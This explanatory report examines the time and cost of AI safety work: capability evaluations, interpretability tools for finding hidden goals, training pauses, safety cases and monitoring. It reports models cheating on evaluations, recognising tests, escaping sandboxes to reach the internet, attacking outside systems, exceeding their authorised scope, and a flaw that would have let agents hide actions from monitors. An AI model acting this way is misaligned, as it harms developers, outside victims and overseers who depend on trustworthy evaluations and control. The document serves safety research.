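METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has found it difficult to test abilities that outgrow its tasks. It calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the result depended mainly on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

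| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR has few tasks long enough to test such a model, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of them. It has also timed people on only a few of its longest tasks. Timing three experts on a single 100-hour task would take 300 hours of skilled labour and at least two and a half working weeks.

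METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed the cheating and other misbehaviour and told METR about it. METR says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks testing a model shortly before release can't determine whether this has happened, because evaluators would need much deeper access to the developer's internal systems.

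### Time for testing before release

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 but only days for newer models. These figures come from one newspaper's report, but if they are roughly right, testing time became much shorter while the models became harder to test.

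Outside evaluators still had little time to test models in early 2026. According to Anthropic's account, which Ivanov quotes, the company gave Apollo Research an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. It released the model in February. Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. More time might have let Apollo build more convincing tests, but repeating the existing ones would not have helped.

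NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle of testing, repair and retesting. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, could not properly test the final version. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own tests for evidence that the repair worked.

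Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version starts too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most serious risks could arise in that period. The attack on Hugging Face also happened earlier in development than such tests would have covered. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company, with the same access as its employees.

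In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for a first version of embedded evaluation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months, about two person-years of labour. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. thezvi notes that the evaluators will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

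Evaluators can build realistic tasks and study earlier versions of a system while it is still being trained, so four months of evaluation need not delay its release by four months. Only tests of the final version, and of any repairs to it, have to wait until that version exists.

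## Inspecting the parts of a trained system

Inspection can reveal a fault before the conditions that trigger it occur. Software engineers have recorded the cost of inspecting ordinary programs since the 1970s, and their figures can be compared with those for newer methods of inspecting neural networks.

### Reading a program line by line

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that IBM used. A team of four examines each piece of code: its designer, its programmer, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from another project. Everyone first studies the code alone. At a meeting, one member explains it in their own words, covering every branch, while the others look for errors. The team records each error but doesn't discuss how to fix it. The programmer then makes the corrections and the moderator checks them. If more than 5%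 of the material has changed, the team inspects everything again.

Fagan's rates for operating-system code give the labour for 1,000 lines:

| Step | Rate | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation by four people | 125 lines an hour | 32 |
| Meeting of four people | 150 lines an hour | 27 |
| Correcting the errors | 16 hours per 1,000 lines | 16 |
| Total | | 75 |

Fagan's own total is 90 to 100 person-hours, which fits his slower rates for inspecting a design. Before anyone ran the program in one IBM project, design and code inspections had found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

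The insurer Aetna tried the method in 1975 on a program of 4,439 lines. Inspectors found 82% of the errors, programmers found the rest in their first tests, and no more appeared in acceptance testing or six months of use. The inspection rates imply about 26 hours of preparation and meetings per participant. With three to five participants, inspection used about 80 to 130 of the project's 372 hours, or 21–35%. This assumes eight-hour days and that the total counts everyone's time. Still, the project took 25% less labour than Aetna's estimating software had predicted. A comparison with a second team would be better evidence of a saving, but the result agrees with Fagan's claim that correcting an error early costs 10 to 100 times less than correcting it late.

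Inspection can also find defects faster than testing. *Inspection is nearly twice as fast*, a summary by the software-quality group IfSQ, cites a 1987 NASA study in which inspectors found about 3.3 defects per hour of work and testers found 1.8. But a large product can need many inspections. A typical release of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch, with about half a million added or changed lines, could require roughly 1,500.

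All of this requires someone who can explain what each line is for, so that the others can compare the explanation with the specification. Nobody can explain the weights of an ordinary trained network this way, so researchers have had to find other things to inspect.

### Features and circuits

When a network processes a prompt, each of its units computes a number, called an activation. A single unit rarely represents just one concept. It may respond to quotation marks, Portuguese and the names of rivers, because networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have units, which researchers call *superposition*. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activation across many units that each correspond to one concept. A *circuit* is a group of features or individual units, along with the connections between them, that carries out a task.

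A common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activations with as few features as possible. If *x* is the list of activations and *x̂* the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises inaccurate descriptions and the second penalises long ones. Suppose two units both have an activation of 3. The autoencoder could describe this with two features, one for each unit, or with a single feature that raises both units equally. Both descriptions are exact, but the second is shorter, so training favours it. A larger λ gives shorter and less accurate descriptions.

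This formula does not guarantee that a feature will match a human concept, or that the autoencoder will find every concept the network uses. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, notes that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### Tracing one answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain in detail, takes six steps:

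1. Run the model on the question and record its activations.
2. Replace parts of the model with a stand-in that researchers have trained to give similar results using features.
3. Label each active feature by looking at other texts that activate it.
4. Draw a graph showing how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
5. Propose an explanation. Here, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together produce "Austin".
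6. Change a step in the model and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

For the last step, Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had memorised the answer, the swap should not have had this effect.

Inspectors can also learn something they did not expect. The researchers set out to show that Claude writes rhyming verse without planning ahead. But when the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed that feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

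These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the features in question, but they don't rule out that it also uses something else. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

### Computing, storage and labour

Training the autoencoders that find these features is expensive. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 of them, using over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models but only three of the 46 layers in the largest, which has 27 billion weights. They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22 million gigabytes), because recomputing them would have cost at least ten times as much as keeping them for weeks.

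Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides tools for inspecting every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first version. The tools have over a trillion weights, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model. Any researcher can use them without training them again. But Google DeepMind also supplies tools aimed at the chat versions of the models, which suggests that a developer who retrains a model may have to retrain some of the tools too.

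People then have to interpret the results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 10,000 prompts would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 person-years, and cost about $2.4 million at the seL4 group's rate of $140,000 per person-year. With Fagan's method, the same labour would be enough to inspect 400,000 lines of code line by line, nearly the whole of the Space Shuttle's main flight program. For the network, it would produce only a partial explanation of 10,000 short answers.

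A large company could staff 17 person-years of work, and a hundred analysts could finish it in about two months because they can work on different prompts at the same time. But covering the three million tasks needed to support a failure rate of one in a million would take more than 5,000 person-years, and an agent's tasks involve far longer texts than the Dallas question. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws the graphs for several openly available models. Other researchers no longer have to write their own, but they still have to interpret the graphs.

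### Networks designed for inspection

Developers could instead train a network that is easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each unit therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept across many units.

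One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers found that one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. The model still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they fixed only the circuit's own parts.

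Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the model should stop recognising that one list was inside another. It did fail in this way, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the value of inspection, because the researchers used their explanation of the circuit to predict a failure in conditions that nobody had tested.

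The researchers analysed only three circuits, choosing tasks that looked simple, and explaining each circuit took roughly a researcher-day. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy at predicting text, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that this kind of network will ever match the most capable models.

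Yudkowsky's careful team refuses to use a large opaque network for any component that people need to understand. These figures help estimate how much computing that rule would add. If such a component accounts for 1% of a system's computing, and making it readable multiplies its computing by 100, the total roughly doubles. If the factor is 1,000, the total is eleven times as large. A developer might accept this for a small monitor or a component that approves actions, but not for the main model. Some components may also need abilities that no sparse network has yet reached, regardless of how much computing the developer is willing to use.

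Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse networks to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with connections called bridges that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. The results so far are preliminary and concern punctuation. To save computation, they suggest training such a pair only on an important narrow subject, such as deception.

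A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This is closer to reading a program line by line. But one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so explaining individual weights is not yet enough to explain what the network does.

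### Searching for hidden goals

An inspector who knows which behaviour to explain can start from one prompt. Before a release, developers have the harder task of finding out whether the model has any tendency they would object to. Researchers can test their methods for finding such tendencies by training a model to have a known fault and checking whether the methods find it.

In one such experiment, reported by Anthropic, researchers trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but its internal features showed signs of it.

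Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a faster method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It translates a model's activations into a short list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. The researchers compute the average effect of a small change at one layer on the activations at the final layer:

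J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

They average over more than 1,000 prompts and all later positions in each text, so that J reflects the model's general tendencies rather than the details of one prompt. To inspect a new prompt, they multiply the activations at that layer by J and convert the result into words as the model normally does. J has to be computed only once for each layer, after which each reading takes little computation. A person can read the resulting words much faster than a circuit diagram.

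For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In tests of alignment, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that were not explicit in the model's output. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test. Suppressing these signals sometimes exposed malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that had been deliberately trained to have faults. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code.

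The listed words could be a side effect of processing that doesn't influence the model's actions, so the researchers also removed the ten strongest of these signals at each of many layers. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that require several steps of unspoken reasoning, and to almost zero when they removed the signals from more layers. It barely changed on simple classification and on finding answers in a given text. This suggests the lens is better suited to finding a deliberate plan than a habit the model follows automatically.

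The lens also misses a lot. It typically finds about 25 active words at any point, and these account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. It works poorly in the first third of the network, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Auditors also need to know how often words like "secretly" appear in a model without the fault, since such a model could produce them when reading a detective story.

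Developers have started to use internal evidence in audits before release, as Anthropic did when it measured test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI's auditor agents mainly search for bad behaviour from the outside. The two approaches could work well together. An agent can try thousands of situations and use a low-compute method like the J-lens to decide which ones deserve a slower analysis.

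### Reading written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning is the easiest kind of inspection because it needs no special tools. At 250 words a minute, a person could read 10,000 records of 1,000 words each in about 670 hours, while tracing 10,000 short prompts would take 30,000 hours. A second language model could read the records faster and pass only the suspicious ones to people.

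A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of the intermediate steps it described. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. If a user gave a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the suggested answer.

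A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the model isn't trying to please the user. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum in one part of the network and working out its last digit in another. When asked how it did this, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. It had presumably learned the explanation from human writing and the method it used from practice, and nothing in training had connected them.

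Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 math problems while suppressing the signals the J-lens reads. The model did much better when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once, apparently because it could keep intermediate results in the text. A model that has to plan a long, complicated deception may likewise have to write down part of the plan. This protection is likely to weaken as models become able to do more without writing.

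Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. This could be one reason o3's written remarks about grading became less frequent. Developers who reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless may therefore lose that reasoning as a source of evidence.

The J-lens offers some protection because it can reveal words the model leaves out, but developers can influence those too. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens during uninterrupted tasks, and the model behaved better. When the researchers suppressed those signals, most of the improvement disappeared. Here the change in the words reflected a real change in behaviour, but auditors can't assume that it always will. They therefore need to check any signal that developers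 have trained on against evidence not used in training.

### What automation could change

The best argument that inspection will become cheap is that most of the labour in circuit tracing is interpretation, and language models are good at reading and summarising. Anthropic suggests that AI assistance might help people interpret the results for longer texts. If an agent could do in five minutes what takes a person three hours, 10,000 prompts would need about 830 agent-hours, or roughly one working day for 100 agents. In the xv6 project, agents reduced the labour of proving software correct by a similar factor.

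But a proof assistant checked the agents' work in that project, and no comparable program can check whether an explanation of a network is right. Interventions like the Texas experiment catch some mistakes, but an explanation can pass every intervention someone tries and still leave out a mechanism that matters elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated work also lacks units simple enough for expressing explanations. If so, faster agents would produce more descriptions without making them more complete.

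Completeness matters most when an inspection finds nothing. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a hidden goal, and their inspection never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the remaining chance depends on how often the inspection would have caught the goal:

| Share of hidden goals the inspection catches | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|
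| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Fagan's inspectors could estimate the share of errors they caught by counting those that turned up later in tests and use. The hidden goals that worry AI developers most might not be discovered until they have caused harm, so auditors have to be tested on planted faults instead. If they find both of two planted faults, they can claim with 95% confidence only that they would catch more than 22% of such faults. To claim more than 86%, they would have to find 20 out of 20, without knowing beforehand what to look for.

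Automation would help because agents could train many models with planted faults and inspect them all. But the resulting figures would apply only to similar faults. A goal that a model acquires by accident during long training may take a different form inside the network from one that researchers add deliberately in a short training run.

Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A similar problem arose in the work on compact proofs, where many small errors, each harmless by itself, added up and made the guarantee useless. If large models commonly work in ways that have no simple description, cheaper labour will not produce a complete explanation, because no short one exists.

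For now, developers can rely on inspection more when it finds a fault than when it finds none. Researchers learned which test to run next from the explanation of the bracket circuit, even though it covered a tiny part of the model. An auditor who sees "secretly" in the J-lens can likewise search for situations in which the model acts on it. When inspection finds no fault, the auditor has no such lead, and a developer who wants to treat the result as evidence of safety must first show that the method would have found a fault if there were one.

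## How the extra work lengthens a project

A developer with enough staff and computers can trace thousands of prompts or run millions of tests in parallel, so the delay in finishing the system depends mainly on the steps that have to wait for something else.

### Steps that have to wait

A project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, which planners call the critical path. Extra work outside that chain adds labour but no delay. LOCK's managers kept much of the assurance work off the critical path by running it alongside the programming. The seL4 group, by contrast, spent roughly its last twenty months mainly on proof.

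Time spent on repairs usually delays the whole project. Suppose each round of diagnosis, redesign, retraining and retesting takes two months, and each version has a 20% chance of passing. On average, four versions will fail before one passes, which adds eight months. Halving the length of a round would save four months, but raising the chance of passing to 50% would save six. Understanding a fault well enough to fix it the first time can therefore save more time than using faster computers to shorten each round.

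Approvals also delay any work that depends on them. Several reviewers can read the same evidence at once, but the team has to wait for the slowest of them, and no reviewer can start on a result before it is available.

Evidence from real use takes time to collect, and developers can shorten the wait only by exposing more people to the system. If 1,000 users each give a model ten tasks a day, a failure that happens once in a million tasks will appear about every 100 days. With 100,000 users it will appear about once a day, but a serious fault could then harm far more people before anyone reacts. Adding users doesn't shorten the wait for failures that take a long time to develop. If a model starts to misbehave only in the second week of a task, testers have to let it run for more than a week to see the problem.

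### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that cannot go faster limits how much anyone can speed up the whole. If a share *f* of the work can go *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a 24-month project needs 12 extra months of safety work, all on the critical path, and AI can do nine of those months' work ten times faster. The nine months shrink to 0.9, the other three stay the same, and the delay falls to 3.9 months. The extra work is then only about three times faster overall. Even if AI did the nine months' work instantly, a three-month delay would remain.

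The same AI may also speed up the rest of the project:

| What AI speeds up | Project without the safety work | Delay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 12 months | 50% |
| Only the safety work | 24 months | 3.9 months | 16% |
| Both | 6 months | 3.9 months | 65% |
| Only the rest of the project | 6 months | 12 months | 200% |

The percentage depends on how the two speed-ups compare:

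new percentage = old percentage × (speed-up of building / speed-up of checking)

In the third row, building is four times faster but checking is only 3.08 times faster, so checking time rises from 50% to 65% of building time. The careful team finishes in under ten months instead of three years, but is proportionally further behind its rival. Yudkowsky's threshold is a percentage except for long projects, so his claim could still be true even if AI shortened every safety task.

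The six months in the table are an assumption, because building a model includes serial steps, such as long training runs. METR used internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up real development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers credited much of the increase to AI. If building became twice as fast and the delay were still 3.9 months, the project would lengthen by about 33%. But a model's rate of improvement is only a rough guide to how quickly a company could finish a project.

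### What could force a redesign

The fictional company in Soares's 2017 list could make its system improve itself within a year if it ignored the consequences. Besides the problems with alarms and blocked topics, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* describes several other reasons to stop and rebuild:

- **Goals.** The programmers can direct the system only by rewarding it on huge numbers of examples, and no such examples exist for the new task. They try to pick out the right concept inside the system, but its internal language keeps changing.
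- **Questions.** They want the system to ask people when it is unsure. It asks far too many questions or far too few, or it can't put them in terms people understand.
- **Structure.** They decide that every computation should serve a known purpose, or that no part should optimise without limit. Either change breaks distant parts of the system.
- **Growth.** Internal processes that balanced each other in a weaker version fall out of balance when the system becomes more capable, and one of them takes over.
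- **Attackers.** The plan requires the system to work among hostile people, who can easily trick or blackmail it. Hardening it takes many months.
- **Strategy.** The intended use turns out to need something unsafe, such as detailed psychological models of people. The team chooses another use and has to redesign the system for it.

Soares also warns that if programmers keep training away whatever sets off their alarms, the alarms may eventually stop without the system having become safe. Finding the underlying cause takes longer, but unless programmers do so, the lack of alarms is not good evidence of safety.

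In a later comment he says the real difficulty probably comes earlier. The team may have a tool that shows the system is planning to kill everyone, but not know how to change the plan. Training against the tool would only teach the system to plan in ways the tool can't detect. The delay would then have no definite length, because extra months help only if the team knows how to use them.

Developers in 2026 have one advantage over the fictional company because current models write much of their reasoning in ordinary language. Soares feared that live monitors might slow a system intolerably. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches. That is substantial but tolerable, though reading a model's reasoning does not tell developers how to repair its goals.

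### The delays of 2026

Developers stopped or postponed work on their most capable models several times in 2026:

| Developer | Work affected | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos model held back | February to June | about 4 months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | after the July attack on Hugging Face | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | more than 2 weeks |
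| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October | shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | at least 6 weeks |

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped running its advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon built a safer way to execute code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. Work on Astra, its next major model, had to meet the strictest requirements, and in mid-August many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to a safer environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

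On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown faults in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

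OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This delay is harder to measure in weeks, because a developer that shelves a release may put the work into a later model instead.

The two training pauses with known lengths total 25 days. Together they would lengthen a 340-day project to 365 days, an increase of about 7%. That is far below 50%, but it leaves out the slower work before and after each pause and counts days when other research continued as full days of delay. Money was a smaller obstacle. Outside experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million.

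Most of this time went into containment and monitoring, which a more careful developer might have put in place earlier. OpenAI paused after failures, so earlier shortcuts caused part of the delay. Yudkowsky's corner-cutting project would not have stopped for repairs, but a real company may have to, because it answers to customers, regulators and outside victims. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and accuses the company of putting growth before safety.

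On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

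Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research may use the model immediately. The wait delays capabilities research by less than 14 days because researchers can keep working with the previous model. They would lose 2.3 days if the new model made them 20% faster, and seven days if it made them twice as fast. The same rule therefore causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research, which is also when the time to examine each model matters most.

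### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deployment to development, including training.

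A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not damage outside systems", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For this example, the developer might argue that the model rarely tries to leave its sandbox, that the sandbox stops nearly every attempt, and that monitors catch the rest in time. Suppose the sandbox fails in one attempt in 1,000 and the monitors miss one escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds unnoticed. But a model capable enough to break out of the sandbox may also be able to avoid the monitors. In the worst case, the monitors miss every escape and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed, so the team has to test both protections against the same capable attacker.

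OpenAI's guidelines indicate how much work the evidence requires. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main items:

- Agents and people check the training tasks and remove those that reward cheating. The programs that grade the model penalise attempts to exploit a task.
- The team tracks how often the model recognises tests, and sets limits beyond which training must stop.
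- Automatic graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so training gives it less incentive to hide bad intentions there.
- Partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service it can reach, after the team has analysed whether that exercise is itself safe.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can edit.
- A live monitor looks for harmful actions, calls a member of staff and can pause the run.

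Several senior managers then review the case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace every use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as writing training data for other models.

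Much of this work need not delay a training run. Engineers can build the storage and the monitors once, and reviewers can check training tasks while another model is still in training. But attacks by the model itself can't start until a version of it exists. Every serious finding then leads to repairs and another round of attacks, and the last review has to come after those repairs.

OpenAI says that safety cases are among the requirements that slow its releases. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out internal use and public release.

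### Evidence for a small or negative tax

Safety work can also make a system more useful, in which case the alignment tax may be close to zero or negative. An agent that does the task it was given is worth more to a customer than one that cheats or exceeds its authority.

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and much more capable. In one test, the company gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests that imitated the original benchmark. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol.

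This is good evidence that one model can improve in both respects, but poor evidence about the tax. Measuring the tax would require comparing Astra with a version trained without the alignment work, to see how capable that version was and when it would have been ready. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release. It also warned users that the new safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, an effect the alignment tests don't measure. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a good result with one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

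The 20% overhead for monitoring is a more direct measurement, but of computing rather than time, and it applies only to the activity that OpenAI monitors. If that activity made up a third of a project's computing, the total would rise by about 7%. Monitors run alongside the model, so they add little calendar time unless they raise an alarm. Even a false alarm can delay the work, because staff are expected to pause it if they can't rule out a critical breach within 30 minutes.

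In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) makes the strongest claim for a negative tax. Over five weeks, he directed a group of AI agents that wrote software, a compiler, the design of a small processor and a large body of mathematics. A proof assistant checked the proofs, and he reviewed none of them himself. He argues that automatic checking made this speed possible, because agents produce plausible mistakes faster than a person can find them and he would otherwise have had to read everything.

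Hickey's records partly support this. During one 117-hour period, he worked for about 37 hours. Over the whole project, 43% of the additions to the mathematics came when he had given no instructions for at least an hour. His agents and the proof checker caught more than 250 numbered errors in 14 days, and no incorrect proof entered the record.

The records can't show how much time proof saved, because nobody built the same things without it. Hickey calculated a ratio for the overhead of verification, but withdrew it the same day when a repeat measurement changed it by a factor of 52. One of his three measurements put the overhead between 10 and 100 times, the range he had hoped to rule out. He is also a specialist in formal methods. The part of his first submitted processor design that the proof assistant had checked contained only about a third of the design's memory cells. His argument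 is most convincing for work that already has a clear specification. A developer can't use a proof assistant to find out whether a language model has a hidden goal, so the saving doesn't extend to the hardest part of alignment.

### Which safety work AI can do

During the September pause, agents searched OpenAI's defences, found faults that people had missed and helped the company resume training in 11 days. A successful escape is easy to recognise, so agents can try many attacks without a person judging each one. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

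Agents did not find every weakness. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found others in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Outside verification is another step that has to wait for the repair, and OpenAI resumed training before it was done.

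Alignment research is harder to hand over to agents. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research papers but made no substantial progress on the research questions. If agents are equally uneven at alignment research, they will greatly speed up writing and running tests and repairing software, but people will still decide what a result means and what to try next. Soares expects work that depends on new concepts to be the most serial, because researchers may need years to replace a misleading framework with a better one.

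An AI agent improving a model's score on a programming test has a clear target and gets quick feedback, but it has neither when making sure that the model will behave well in untested situations. AI will therefore probably speed up building more than checking for some time. This would affect the ratio in Amdahl's law and raise the careful project's delay as a percentage, even as both get faster.

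### Competition

Whether a developer accepts a delay depends on how far ahead it is. The introduction to Soares's list says that a careful group should aim for a lead of more than a year. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks, and would fall behind if it waited 3.9 months.

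The extra work is also a greater burden for a company that acts alone. Before OpenAI took its training offline, its former researcher Steven Adler questioned whether the security was worth it for a single company. He argued that cutting data centres off from the internet completely would practically require research teams to move into them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose a less drastic solution, in which models train on a large stored copy of web pages. Anthropic had begun restricting internet access for its newer models two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so neither company bore the disadvantage alone for long.

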